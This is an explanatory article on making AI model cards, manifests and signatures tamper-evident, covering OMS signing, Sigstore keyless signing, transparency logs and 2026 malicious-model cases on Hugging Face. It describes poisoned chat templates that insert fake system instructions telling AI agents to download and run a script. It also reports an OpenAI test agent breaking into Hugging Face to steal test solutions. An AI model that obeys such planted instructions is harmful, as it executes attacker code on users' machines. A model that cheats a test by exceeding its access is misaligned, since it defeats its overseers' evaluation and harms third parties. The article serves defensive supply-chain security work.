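# Tamper resistance of provenance and compliance records for AI models

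## What the records are and how they can be tampered with

Companies and researchers who release AI models often publish information about them, such as what data they were trained on, how they scored on standard tests, and whether they meet a legal requirement. Much of this information now comes in formats that software can read, and a statement in such a format is a *record*. The exact thing a record describes, such as a particular set of files, is its *subject*. The person or program that checks the record before relying on it is the *verifier*. A bank might use a program to ensure that its staff download only models that have a signed record and a passing test score. An attacker who can tamper with the record can then get a bad model past the program.

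### Kinds of record

The most familiar record is the model card, a short document that accompanies a model. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the card is also the model's front page and has a block of structured metadata at the top. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* asks developers to describe the model, its intended uses and limitations, its training and its evaluation results. One metadata field, base_model, holds the name of the model from which the publisher derived this one. The publisher fills in most of this information. According to Hugging Face's *Evaluate on the Hub*, the test scores on a card often come from the model's author too, unlike those on a public leaderboard.

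A software bill of materials (SBOM) is an inventory of a program's components, where they came from and any known security flaws in them. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds the training data, the configuration and the *weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) examined model cards and the two common inventory formats, SPDX and CycloneDX. It found that model cards are self-reported and enforce no checks on the data or code behind a model. The inventory formats can record a file's checksum, but they don't cryptographically link a set of weights to the data that produced it. Safronov and colleagues were comparing these formats with their own design, so they had a reason to look for gaps, but this one is easy to confirm because anybody can type the name of a dataset into an inventory.

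Build provenance records the sources, steps and system used to make a file. An evaluation result gives a model's score on a test. A compliance declaration states that the model satisfies a law, a standard or a company's policy. It usually depends on the other records. For example, a claim that a model was tested for bias is no more reliable than the test results supporting it.

### Digests, signatures, certificates and attestations

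A *digest* is a short, fixed-length value that a program computes from a file with a cryptographic hash function. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits whether the input is a one-line note or a hundred-gigabyte weight file. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), the US government's specification for SHA-256 and related functions, requires that it be computationally infeasible to find an input that produces a given digest, or to find two different inputs that produce the same one. Any change to a file will therefore almost certainly change its digest.

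The requirement about two inputs matters because an attacker who can create a harmless file and a malicious file with the same digest can get a reviewer to approve the harmless one, then submit the other. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, part of a framework for securing how people build and distribute software, describes this attack for the older function SHA-1. Nobody has published two files with the same SHA-256 digest. The best known attacks work only on versions of SHA-256 cut down to 38 of its 64 rounds.

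But if the same website holds both a file and its digest, an attacker who controls the website can replace both, and the new pair will match. The verifier therefore needs a *signature*, which shows who wrote the digest.

The signer holds two large numbers generated together, a private key that stays secret and a public key that can go to anyone. To sign a record R, the signer computes its digest H(R) and combines it with the private key to get the signature. The verifier recomputes H(R) from the copy received and runs a checking procedure on that digest, the signature and the public key. The check passes only if the record is unchanged and the signature came from the matching private key. Some schemes skip the separate hashing step, but the logic is the same. NIST's *Digital Signatures* describes two resulting assurances, that the claimed signer signed the information and that nobody modified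 it afterwards. These assurances may not last, because NIST does not expect the signature algorithms in its *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) to withstand a large quantum computer. The US government approved two replacements in August 2024.

Checking a signature shows which key made it, but not who owns the key. As NIST points out, anyone with a working key pair can sign a message and claim that the President of the United States signed it. A *certificate* is a small document that contains a public key and its owner's name, signed by a certification authority that has checked the owner's identity. The verifier must then trust the authority and already know its public key. Every scheme for protecting records has at least one *trust root*, which is a party, key or device that a verifier must accept without further proof. Some schemes also enter signatures in a transparency log, a public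 list from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed, so that outsiders can spot a misused identity.

A bare signature on a file carries only about one bit of meaning, as SLSA's *Software attestations* explains, and the signer and verifier must agree beforehand on what it means, such as "we made this" or "this is fit for release". An *attestation* makes the meaning explicit by combining a statement, which identifies the subject (normally by digest) and gives some facts about it, with a signature over that statement. The signature then shows only who made the statement. Engineers also use "attestation" for the signed report that a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor, can produce about the code it is running.

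### Three kinds of claim

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, sorts signed claims about models into three kinds. An integrity claim has the form "this model has this digest", a provenance claim "this model came out of this process with these inputs", and a property claim "this model has property P", where P could be a test score. Build provenance and bills of materials consist mostly of provenance claims. Evaluation results and compliance declarations are property claims, and a model card may mix all three.

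Every one of these claims ends with "as attested by identity A". A valid signature on "the model scored 81.2, as attested by A" therefore establishes that A made the claim, but not that the model scored 81.2. The Coalition notes that signing by itself does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, but it goes too far elsewhere in the same paper when it writes that consumers can believe the contents of an attestation once the signature proves valid.

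The group uses the "claimant model", in which a consumer first decides whether to trust A, then checks the signature, and trusts A less if the claim turns out to be false. This gives A a reason to be honest, provided that someone eventually discovers false claims.

### Five ways a record can fail

A fictional example helps to tell the possible failures apart. Tarn Labs publishes a language model called Plover as three files: the weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces that the model reads. Tarn lists the three files and their digests in a *manifest*, then computes one overall digest from that list. It puts the overall digest on Plover's model card, along with three other facts: Plover's base model is Curlew, an open model from another developer; Plover scores 81.2 on a standard benchmark; and Tarn stands behind that score until 30 June. Tarn then signs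 the card and prints a QR code in its brochure that leads to the card's web page.

If someone edits the card so that 81.2 becomes 91.2, the result is an *altered* record. Its digest no longer matches the one Tarn signed, so the signature check fails and the verifier rejects the card. In SLSA's equivalent for software, an attacker builds a program from hostile source code and then edits the provenance to name the official source.

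A *forged* record is one that somebody else creates in Tarn's name. The forger writes a new card with a score of 91.2 and signs it with their own key. The signature is valid, so a verifier will detect the forgery only by checking the signature against Tarn's public key. If the forger signs with Tarn's stolen private key, the card passes that check too, and limiting the harm depends on how soon Tarn notices the theft and how it warns people.

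In a *swap*, an attacker leaves Tarn's card unchanged but replaces Plover's weights with their own, or copies the card onto a different model. The signature check correctly passes because the signature covers the card, which has not changed. To catch the swap, the verifier must also compute the digests of the three files on disk and compare them with those in the signed card. The signature contains a digest of the card, while the card contains the digests of the files, and it is easy to check the first and forget the second. If Tarn had left the file digests off the card, the verifier would have nothing to compare. An attacker can also place a sticker over the printed QR code to direct readers to the genuine card of another model.

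By August the card is out of date, perhaps because Tarn discovered in May that some of the benchmark's questions had been in Plover's training data and withdrew the score. A reseller who keeps showing the old card is *replaying* it. The files still match and the signature is still valid, since signed contents reflect the moment of signing, as the Coalition for Secure AI notes. The verifier needs to check the card's date against the current date, and needs a separate way to learn of the withdrawal, because the old card doesn't show it.

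Finally, the record may be *false from the start*. Somebody at Tarn may have written 81.2 when Plover scored 74.6, or Tarn may have run the benchmark on a stronger version that it never released. The card may also name Curlew as the base model when Tarn used one whose licence forbids this use. Every check described so far would still pass, because the card is exactly what Tarn signed, belongs to these files and is in date. An honest typing error would also pass, as would false provenance from a build system that attackers control, if that system signs its own output.

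A signature alone therefore protects against alteration, and against forgery as long as the private key stays secret and the verifier knows whose key to expect. It helps against a swap only if somebody recomputes the files' digests, and against replay only if somebody checks the date and looks for withdrawals. It doesn't stop Tarn from signing a false record, but it gives a customer evidence to show a court or regulator, since Tarn cannot easily deny having signed the card.

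### Tamper-proof and tamper-evident

A signature makes a record *tamper-evident*. Anyone who holds a copy of Plover's card can edit the copy, and the signature only makes the edit detectable. A tamper-proof record, taken literally, would be one that nobody could change. The Coalition subtitled its paper "Building towards tamper-proof ML metadata records", and vendors use the word freely. EPFL, the Swiss technical university, applies "tamper-evident" to devices and processes that make unauthorised access easy to detect, and adds on the same page that no single solution counts as tamper-proof.

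A signature on a model card protects only a verifier who checks it and refuses the model if the check fails, just as a tamper-evident seal on a medicine bottle protects only a patient who looks at it. A user who downloads Plover and loads it straight into memory gets no benefit from Tarn's signature.

### Who does the tampering

How much a record is worth also depends on who is trying to subvert it. Five adversaries cover most of the known cases.

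- An outsider has no legitimate access to the developer's systems or to the site that distributes the model. Outsiders can still publish look-alikes under similar names, and sometimes they find a way in. In the CodeCov case, as recounted in SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage from which users downloaded directly.
- A compromised host is a distribution site, or a mirror of one, that attackers control or whose operator is hostile. It can swap files, serve old versions or drop the record entirely. The Coalition for Secure AI writes that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a distributor altering a model. That holds only for users who insist on a signature from the right party, since a host that strips the signature leaves everyone else with nothing to check.
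- A compromised build system produces bad files through the proper channel. The attackers who broke into SolarWinds, a software company, planted an implant on its build platform that added malicious behaviour during each build. An insider who can change a model between the end of training and its publication has similar power, which is why the Coalition recommends signing at both points.
- A dishonest developer holds the genuine private key and can sign whatever it likes. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that self-reported evaluations provide "very little confidence" on their own. Outside testing was not much of a safeguard either: it rested almost entirely on trust in the developers, who often changed a model between the outside tests and the release.
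- The owner of the hardware has physical possession of the machine that produces a signed report and can attack the chip itself. Scher and Thiergart noted that Nvidia had not designed the secure mode of its AI chips to withstand advanced physical attacks, and that the chips had not undergone enough real-world testing to justify confidence.

One company can hold several of these positions. If Tarn tests Plover on its own servers, then signs and publishes the score itself, the dishonest developer and the hardware owner are the same party, and no one outside Tarn helped produce the 81.2.

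## Whether the files are the ones recorded

A customer who downloads Plover first needs to know whether the three files on their disk are the three that Tarn's card describes. The files have *integrity* if their bytes are the same as the bytes that somebody recorded. Integrity doesn't establish who made the record, since even a digest from an anonymous stranger can show that the bytes match. It also doesn't establish that the model is safe to run. A file with a trojan inside has perfect integrity if the publisher uploaded it with that trojan. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), an article on a German site about AI, warns developers that a hash shows only that a file hasn't changed, and that the file may still be harmful.

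### One manifest for the whole model

Besides its weights and tokenizer, a language model needs a configuration file, which describes its structure, and usually a *chat template*, which turns the conversation into the exact text the model reads. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), a report for the security site Malspark, describes the template as a small program that the software running the model applies before every reply. The template can add instructions that never appear in the chat window. Some publishers keep it in its own file and others in the tokenizer's settings, which is where Tarn keeps Plover's.

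If Tarn signed each of Plover's files separately, the signature on last year's tokenizer file would still be valid today. An attacker or a careless script could put that file next to this year's weights, and every check would pass on a combination that Tarn never released. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives this mixing of signed files as a weakness of per-file signing. A tokenizer that didn't fit the weights at all would probably produce gibberish, which somebody would notice, but an old chat template with a flaw that Tarn has since fixed would be much harder to spot.

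Signing the whole model as one large file would prevent the mixing, but Red Hat objects that even a small configuration edit would then mean signing and distributing many gigabytes again. A signed manifest avoids both problems because it has one signature for the whole model and a separate digest for each file. The Coalition for Secure AI adds that a verifier can then check only the files in use, which helps when a site offers the same weights in several formats.

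Some publishers sign only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested an attack through templates and metadata files against Sigstore, an open-source signing project, in a common set-up where the signature covers only some of a model's files. The signature gave no protection because it didn't cover the altered files. Signing the whole bundle and checking it when the model runs would have blocked the attack. According to the paper, open model sites rarely work this way because people there treat templates as code to edit freely.

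### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, maintains a format for such manifests called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents it as suitable for models of any format and size. Tarn would sign Plover with it as follows.

1. Tarn's software computes a digest dᵢ = H(fᵢ) for every file fᵢ in Plover's folder. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, the manual for the format's reference library, SHA-256 is the default. For large files Tarn can switch on splitting, and the library then computes a digest for each part of one billion bytes, so that several processor cores can work at once. A 5.2-gigabyte weight file takes up six lines of the manifest instead of one.
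2. The software pairs each file's path with its digest and writes the list M in a standard form. The same entries in a different order, or with different spacing, would produce a different digest, so signer and verifier must agree on the layout down to the last byte. OMS uses the in-toto statement, a layout that engineers already use for attestations about software.
3. The software may also compute one root digest over the list, so that other documents can refer to the whole model by a single value. This is the overall digest on Plover's card.
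4. Tarn signs the list with its private key. The signature goes into a separate file beside the model, together with what a verifier needs to check it, such as a certificate. Keeping it separate means that nobody has to redesign a model format to make room for it.

The customer's software first checks the signature on M. If the signature is valid, the software hashes the files on its own disk in the same way and compares the results with the digests in M. Plover then passes if H(f′ᵢ) = dᵢ for every file f′ᵢ on the disk and the paths on the disk are the same as those in M. Sigstore's *model_signing*, the overview of the same library, notes that verification has no default settings for the signature check because the customer has to state whose signature to expect.

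### One changed file and one extra file

Suppose somebody rewrites the chat template in a customer's copy of Plover. In a separate case, somebody leaves Tarn's files alone and puts a fourth file, helper.py, in the folder. These are the digests that the customer's software would compare, cut to their first four characters:

| File | Tarn's manifest | Disk, template rewritten | Disk, file added |
|---|---|---|---|
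| weights | 5f1c | 5f1c | 5f1c |
| configuration | a83e | a83e | a83e |
| tokenizer | 0b97 | e246 | 0b97 |
| helper.py | not listed | not present | 77d0 |

After the template is rewritten, the signature on the manifest is still valid because the manifest hasn't changed. The weights and configuration still match it, but the tokenizer file doesn't, and that one mismatch is enough to reject the whole model. Red Hat ran a similar test on a real model, IBM's Granite 3.2. It signed the model and then deleted the configuration file, and verification failed with the message "Signature mismatch". The message was a little misleading, because the signature was valid and the problem was that the files no longer matched the signed list. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, the library's change log, version 1.1.0 made these errors more informative.

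All three of Tarn's files still match after helper.py is added, so the check fails only if the software also looks for files on disk that are missing from the manifest. The library does this by default, because it hashes the entire folder and compares the complete lists. Checking for extra files matters when the software that loads a model also runs or loads other files it finds in the folder. Version 1.1.0 added an option to ignore files outside the manifest, and a customer who turned it on would accept Plover with helper.py beside it.

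It's easy to see why people wanted that option. A text file saved in the model's folder by mistake would make an intact model fail the check. Presumably to avoid such false alarms, IBM's instructions for its signed Granite models, *Signature verification*, ask users to make sure that no files have been added, removed or modified before they run the check, although the check is mainly meant to detect those changes.

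Signers can leave files out too. By default the library skips files belonging to Git, the version-control system behind most model repositories, and it stops with an error at symbolic links, which are pointers to files stored elsewhere. The example in Sigstore's overview also skips README.md, which is the model card on Hugging Face. If a publisher copied the example, the signature wouldn't cover the card, and anyone could change the card's score to 91.2 without invalidating the signature. Tarn signs its card separately because the card contains the overall digest, so including the card in the manifest would require the digest to cover a file containing itself.

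The checking software can fail as well. Release 1.0.1 of the library fixed a bug in its command-line tool. After a failed verification, the tool also printed that verification had passed and exited with a success code. Automated scripts often check only that code, so a script that relied on the tool could have loaded a tampered model.

### When to run the check

A check made right after download can't detect later changes to the files. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) considers an attacker who changes a model in transit, at the site that hosts it, or on the user's own storage, and cites an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking at upload, at deployment and whenever someone builds another model on top of the original. The Coalition for Secure AI says the last check should ideally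 run immediately before the software loads the model from disk into memory.

Hashing the files that often takes time, because the work grows in proportion to file size. Gan and Ghodsi report up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a model with about 1.6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. At four bytes per parameter that is roughly 6.4 gigabytes, so a 600-gigabyte model would take about 40 minutes at the same pace. Splitting the files shortens this. Gan and Ghodsi's system hashes on the graphics processor (GPU), and it was up to 269 times as fast for models as their baseline on an ordinary processor. It hashes the weights in GPU memory, though, so a chat template would need a separate check.

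Someone also has to make the check compulsory. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that enforcement is still manual when a server downloads a model to run it. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on for Kubernetes, a system for running software on clusters of machines, that inserts the check automatically. It does so only for jobs that an administrator has labelled, so it skips any job the administrator forgets to label.

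### Copies with new digests

Many people who run models on their own computers download a *quantised* copy instead of the developer's original files. In a quantised copy, someone has rounded the weights so that each takes up less space. Rounding from 16 bits per weight to 4 cuts a 16-gigabyte file to about 4 gigabytes, and the model usually behaves almost the same.

The digest, however, is completely different, and a mismatch doesn't show how much two files differ. A customer who compares a quantised Plover with Tarn's manifest learns only that it isn't Tarn's file, which is true of both faithful and sabotaged copies. Tarn's test score doesn't automatically carry over either. Tarn measured 81.2 on the original weights, and the small copy might score 80.9 or 74. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this the verifiability gap in the supply of quantised models.

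The usual answer is for whoever converts or retrains a model to sign the result, as the Coalition for Secure AI recommends. The customer must then trust the converter as well as Tarn. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes the extra work, since every transformation requires new hashes and a new signature. Sharif, in an Internet-Draft (a proposal that anyone may submit to the body that standardises internet protocols), suggests signing both the full-precision and the quantised weights. That works well when Tarn quantises the model itself, but often a stranger does it and Tarn has never seen the file.

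### Names that move

A repository name normally refers to the latest files its owner has uploaded. A security team might review Plover on Monday and approve it by name. If Tarn, or someone with Tarn's password, replaces the files on Wednesday, a server that restarts on Thursday will download the new files under the approved name.

*Pinning* closes this gap. The team records the digest of the files it reviewed, and its software rejects any others. KIberblick advises teams to record both the SHA-256 digest and the commit, an identifier for one saved state of a repository, then to distribute exactly that file internally and review each new version. A customer can use the commit to request a particular version and the digest to confirm that they received it. The digest needs to come from the customer's own notes because attackers may control the hosting site. AI agents hacked Hugging Face earlier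 in 2026 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*).

The team also has to review the files it downloads. Pillar Security's *LLM backdoors at the inference level*, which described poisoned chat templates in July 2025, warned that attackers can make a repository display a clean template online while the download contains a different one. Pinning also delays Tarn's repairs, because a customer who rejects every new file doesn't get them until somebody reviews them.

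### The malicious models of November 2026

On 26 November 2026 Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total by the next day. All five were GGUF files, a format popular for running models on personal computers. A GGUF file holds the weights, the tokenizer data and usually the chat template. The report's headline refers to victims, but the download figure isn't a count of people, and KIberblick points out that nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected.

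One of the two accounts responsible, Mir2k, published two models, which had 1,488 and 458 downloads according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Both files carried a Windows trojan after the end of the weights, in a region that loading software never reads, so the models worked normally. Mir2k uploaded them with clean templates on 22 and 24 November, then replaced both templates twice on 26 November. From then on, the templates contained an instruction for the models to begin each answer with a command that would unpack and start the trojan if the user ran it. Loading a model did not start the trojan. ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus software and scanners for malicious code in model files raised no alert.

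Pinning would have helped a team that had downloaded one of these models on 24 November. In a GGUF file, one digest covers both the template and the weights, so the new template changed the digest and a pinned server would have rejected the new version. But the file the team already had also contained the trojan, and its digest would have kept matching the pin. Pinning would therefore have protected the team from the trigger but not from the trojan. Someone who first downloaded and pinned the model on 27 November would have pinned the version with both.

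A different kind of check catches the hidden program. The loader for Safetensors, another common format for weights, rejects any file that the declared weights don't fill exactly, so there is no room for such a program. Düzgün also published a tool that finds hidden data in GGUF files and rebuilds them without it. The rebuilt file has the same weights but a new digest, so a customer who pinned the original digest can't use it to tell the repair from an attack.

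A signature wouldn't have stopped the Mir2k account either. It could have signed both models with its own key, or used keyless signing, which ties a signature to an online identity. The models would then have passed every step of the OMS check for a customer who accepted that signer. Comparing the files with the original developer's manifest wouldn't have settled the matter, because Mir2k advertised its models as altered versions with the safety training removed, and customers therefore expected the files to differ.

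The second account, timdedid, published three models with 482 downloads in total. Their template checked the user's message for a common phrase and, when it found the phrase, inserted a fake system instruction telling any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. A user who pinned one of these files would have received the same malicious template every time.

Digests were more useful for finding copies. The three timdedid files were identical byte for byte, and on 29 November KIberblick found the same file under a different name on Ollama, another site for downloading models. It identified the file without downloading the model, because the SHA-256 digest in Ollama's manifest matched the one from Düzgün's analysis. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by then, but the copy on Ollama was still available and showed 173 downloads. A search by digest would have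 missed a version that differed by even one byte.

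## Who signed the record

Matching digests show that a model's files are intact, but not who wrote the list of digests. The customer also needs *authenticity*, which means that the record comes from the party it names. A valid signature proves only that somebody used a particular private key to sign this exact record. A further step has to connect the key to Tarn Labs, and the customer must have intended to trust Tarn Labs.

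### Connecting a key to a name

An OMS signature file includes the key or certificate needed to check it, but a forger can include their own key instead. Software that trusts whatever key is in the file will accept any forgery correctly signed with that key. To verify who signed it, the customer needs information obtained separately from the file, and the signing methods differ mainly in what that information is.

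Tarn can generate one long-lived key pair, use it for years and publish the public key on its website, where customers save a copy. Customers then need to trust only Tarn, and that its website was genuine on the day they copied the key. But a thief who copies the private key can sign as Tarn for as long as customers accept that key, and the thief's signatures look exactly like Tarn's. Replacing the key is also awkward, because a customer who gets an email announcing a new key has to work out whether Tarn sent it.

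With a company certificate, the customer instead stores the public key of a certification authority, which may be public or run by the company itself. Tarn can then change its own keys without contacting anyone, because each new key comes with a new certificate. However, the customer relies on the authority to check names properly and guard its own key. Tarn could also sign its own certificate, though Red Hat warns that many organisations' security policies discourage this. A self-signed certificate attaches a name to a key without anyone having checked the name, so it gives the customer no more assurance than the key alone.

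Sigstore offers *keyless signing* instead. A key still exists, but Tarn doesn't have to keep it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends the method as the default for every system that trains models. It works like this:

1. A Tarn engineer, or the automated job that trains Plover, logs in through an identity provider such as GitHub. The provider issues a signed token that states who logged in.
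2. The signing software creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certification authority. The authority checks the token and issues a certificate that binds the key to that login. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model.
3. The software signs the manifest and enters the signature and certificate in a transparency log.
4. Tarn publishes the signature, the certificate and a proof of the log entry alongside the model.

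The certificate has expired by the time a customer downloads Plover, so the customer's software checks the time in the log entry and accepts the signature if the certificate was valid then. Someone who steals the key a day later therefore cannot use it to produce a signature the software will accept.

| Method | What the customer must already have | What an impostor needs | Whom the customer relies on besides Tarn |
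|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key | Tarn's public key | Tarn's private key | Nobody |
| Company certificate | The authority's public key and Tarn's name | Tarn's private key, or a false certificate | The certification authority |
| Keyless signing | Tarn's login name, its login provider and Sigstore's public keys | Access to Tarn's login, or a false certificate | The login provider, Sigstore's authority and the log |

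Keyless signing suits labs that guard their keys poorly, as most labs probably do. It also has the most trust roots of the three options, which the log is meant to compensate for.

### How a transparency log works

A transparency log can hold millions of entries, too many for every customer to download. Log operators therefore arrange the digests of the entries in a *Merkle tree*, so that a customer can confirm that an entry is in the log from a handful of digests.

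Suppose a log has eight entries, with digests d₁ to d₈, and Plover's entry is number 5. The log joins the digests in four neighbouring pairs and hashes each pair, so that d₅₆ = H(d₅, d₆). It then hashes the four results in pairs to get d₁₂₃₄ and d₅₆₇₈, and hashes those two to get the *root*, a single digest for the whole log. The log operator signs the root.

To prove that Plover's entry is in the log, the operator sends three digests: d₆, d₇₈ and d₁₂₃₄. The customer's software does the rest.

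1. It computes d₅ from Plover's entry.
2. It computes d₅₆ = H(d₅, d₆).
3. It computes d₅₆₇₈ = H(d₅₆, d₇₈).
4. It computes H(d₁₂₃₄, d₅₆₇₈) and compares the result with the signed root.

If the root digest computed from the proof matches the log's root digest, the entry is in the log. Faking a proof for a missing entry would require finding different inputs with the same digest, which nobody knows how to do for SHA-256. Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one digest to the proof. A proof for a log with a billion entries needs about 30 digests, since 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion, and 30 SHA-256 digests take up 960 bytes.

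A similar short proof shows that an old version of the log is the beginning of the current one. Anyone who kept last month's root can therefore detect whether the operator has since removed or changed an entry.

The one large gap in these proofs is that a dishonest operator could keep two versions of the log, one with a forged Plover entry to show to a customer and one without it to show to Tarn. Each version has its own root with a valid signature, and every proof works against the matching root, so neither Tarn nor the customer can discover this *split view* alone. If they compare roots for the same number of entries, they will see two different values, both signed by the operator, which is strong evidence of cheating. In practice customers and developers don't compare roots, so somebody independent has to collect and compare them. The attack requires control of the log or its signing key,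 so someone who has only stolen Tarn's password can't do it.

A dishonest insider can pass off a new model as an official release even if the log is honest. The log accepts the entry, the customer's software finds a valid signature with a valid proof, and the model passes. Sigstore says the log prevents this by helping with monitoring, but the log only stops the insider from keeping the signature hidden. That helps only if Tarn runs a program that reads new entries under its own name and compares them with its list of real releases. Customers can't do this for Tarn because they can't tell an unauthorised release from a real one.

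A monitor that looks only for Tarn's exact name will also miss anyone signing under a similar name.

### "Signed, therefore from Tarn"

Suppose a customer's software reports a valid signature from tarn-labs on the model Plover, and the customer concludes that Tarn Labs released it. That conclusion follows only if nobody but Tarn Labs can sign as tarn-labs, the name exactly matches the one Tarn Labs signs under, and the customer knew to expect that name before checking.

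Signers have lost sole control of their keys before. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, installed Windows drivers with valid signatures from two Taiwanese hardware makers, almost certainly made with stolen keys. Keyless signing leaves no lasting key to steal, so a thief would instead trick an engineer out of a password or take over the automated job that signs releases. Tarn might end the misuse sooner, because it can lock an account faster than it can persuade every customer to stop trusting a key. But anything the thief signed in the meantime would still have a genuine certificate and log entry.

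Software that expects "tarn-labs" will reject "tam-labs", but a person could easily confuse them because they look almost the same on many screens. The login provider has to match too, because otherwise a stranger who registered Tarn's name with another provider could sign under it. The verification command in Red Hat's example requires both the name and the provider.

Matching the signer's name exactly gives no protection if the attacker supplied the expected name. If a customer reads on an attacker's model page that "releases are signed by tam-labs" and types that name into the command, verification will succeed, because the software compares the attacker's claim with the attacker's signature. The expected name needs to come from somewhere the attacker doesn't control, such as Tarn's own website or a contract.

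HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) shows how little effort a convincing page takes. In May an impostor published a fake of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, copying the model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's real card. The one difference was an instruction to run a script that installed password-stealing software. The malicious code was in a function named as if it verified a checksum. If OpenAI's card had named the expected signer, the impostor could have changed that name just as easily. The fake reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers those numbers almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names in one of two machine-made patterns, so popularity is a poor substitute for knowing the publisher.

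From September 2026 another impostor uploaded fakes of small test versions of Qwen2, an open model from Alibaba, without imitating the publisher. The security firm Pluto Security traced 31 malicious repositories to seven Hugging Face accounts, according to Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*. The most popular, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no model, but it did contain a script that installed a hidden cryptocurrency miner on the computers of users who let the repository's Python code run. The repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, though Pluto warned that this isn't the number of infected servers. The attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000.

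Hugging Face's automatic scanners didn't flag the repository because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and the harmful behavior came from ordinary Python code. After complaints, Hugging Face and the Chinese platform ModelScope deleted the accounts involved in the first wave, but nineteen more repositories appeared within days.

Like Mir2k, this attacker could have signed every upload. A signature would have helped only customers who insisted on Alibaba's, and they would not have downloaded from MENXIANGYU anyway. The victims presumably searched for a model's name and didn't look closely at the account name in front of it.

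Attackers can also change names easily. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a case that the security firm JFrog investigated in November. A new account published a fake variant of Llama, Meta's open model, and five hours later the same account published another fake under a new name. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. None of the attackers in these cases needed a lab's key or password.

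Abandoned names are harder to guard against. Suppose Tarn rebrands, opens a new account and deletes tarn-labs. If the site lets anyone reuse a deleted name, a stranger can register tarn-labs and upload a new "Plover", and old scripts that download Plover by name will fetch it. If customers identify Tarn by its account name on that site, the stranger's signatures will pass too. Checking the spelling, knowing which name to expect and protecting the account from theft don't prevent this. Email addresses have the same weakness once a company lets its web domain lapse.

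If a stranger takes over a signer's account name, a long-lived key protects better than keyless signing, because the stranger doesn't get the private key. Some login providers, including GitHub, reduce the problem by giving each account a permanent number. A verifier who checks the number as well as the name will notice the new owner.

### The breach at Hugging Face

In all of these cases Hugging Face itself was working normally, but in July 2026 an AI agent broke into it. OpenAI was testing the agent's ability to find and exploit software flaws. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later account, which concluded that the agent was trying to cheat. It had inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions to its test and broke in to steal them. Investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agent's actions, dated 9 to 13 July.

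The agent took credentials, got into an internal database and the company's source code, and gained administrator rights on several groups of servers, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*. The obvious worry was that it had used this access to change some of the models that other people download.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), of 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and said that the company had verified its container images and software packages as clean. The fuller account of 27 July reported that the only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test, and that no other public models, datasets, applications or packages were affected.

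There is no particular reason to doubt this, since altered weights would have been useless to an agent looking for test answers. But the evidence comes from the company's investigation of its own logs. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no unauthorised package doesn't mean the agent lacked the access to publish one.

A producer's signature would let customers check a model's weights for themselves. If an intruder with similar access replaced Plover's weights to sabotage the model, they couldn't sign a manifest for the new weights, because Tarn's private key isn't on Hugging Face's servers. A customer who insists on Tarn's signature would reject those weights. After the breach, that customer could also recheck every copy of Plover they hold without waiting for Hugging Face's investigators.

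The intruder can still delete the signature, put back an older signed version, or edit the model card to name a different signer. Changing the name works on new customers but not on those who already have Tarn's name on file. The disclosure also advised users to replace their *access tokens*, the secret strings that let software act on an account. A thief with Tarn's token could upload files as Tarn and, if the site also signs models for its users, might get a signature as well.

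### When the hub does the signing

Most people who publish models won't learn to use a signing tool, so some *hubs*, the sites that host models, have tried signing models for them. NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle did this differently, so their users end up trusting different parties.

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes on NGC, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The company describes NGC as the first major hub to offer signing. NVIDIA signs each version just before publication and marks the model's page with a "Signed" badge. Customers check the signature with NVIDIA's certificate.

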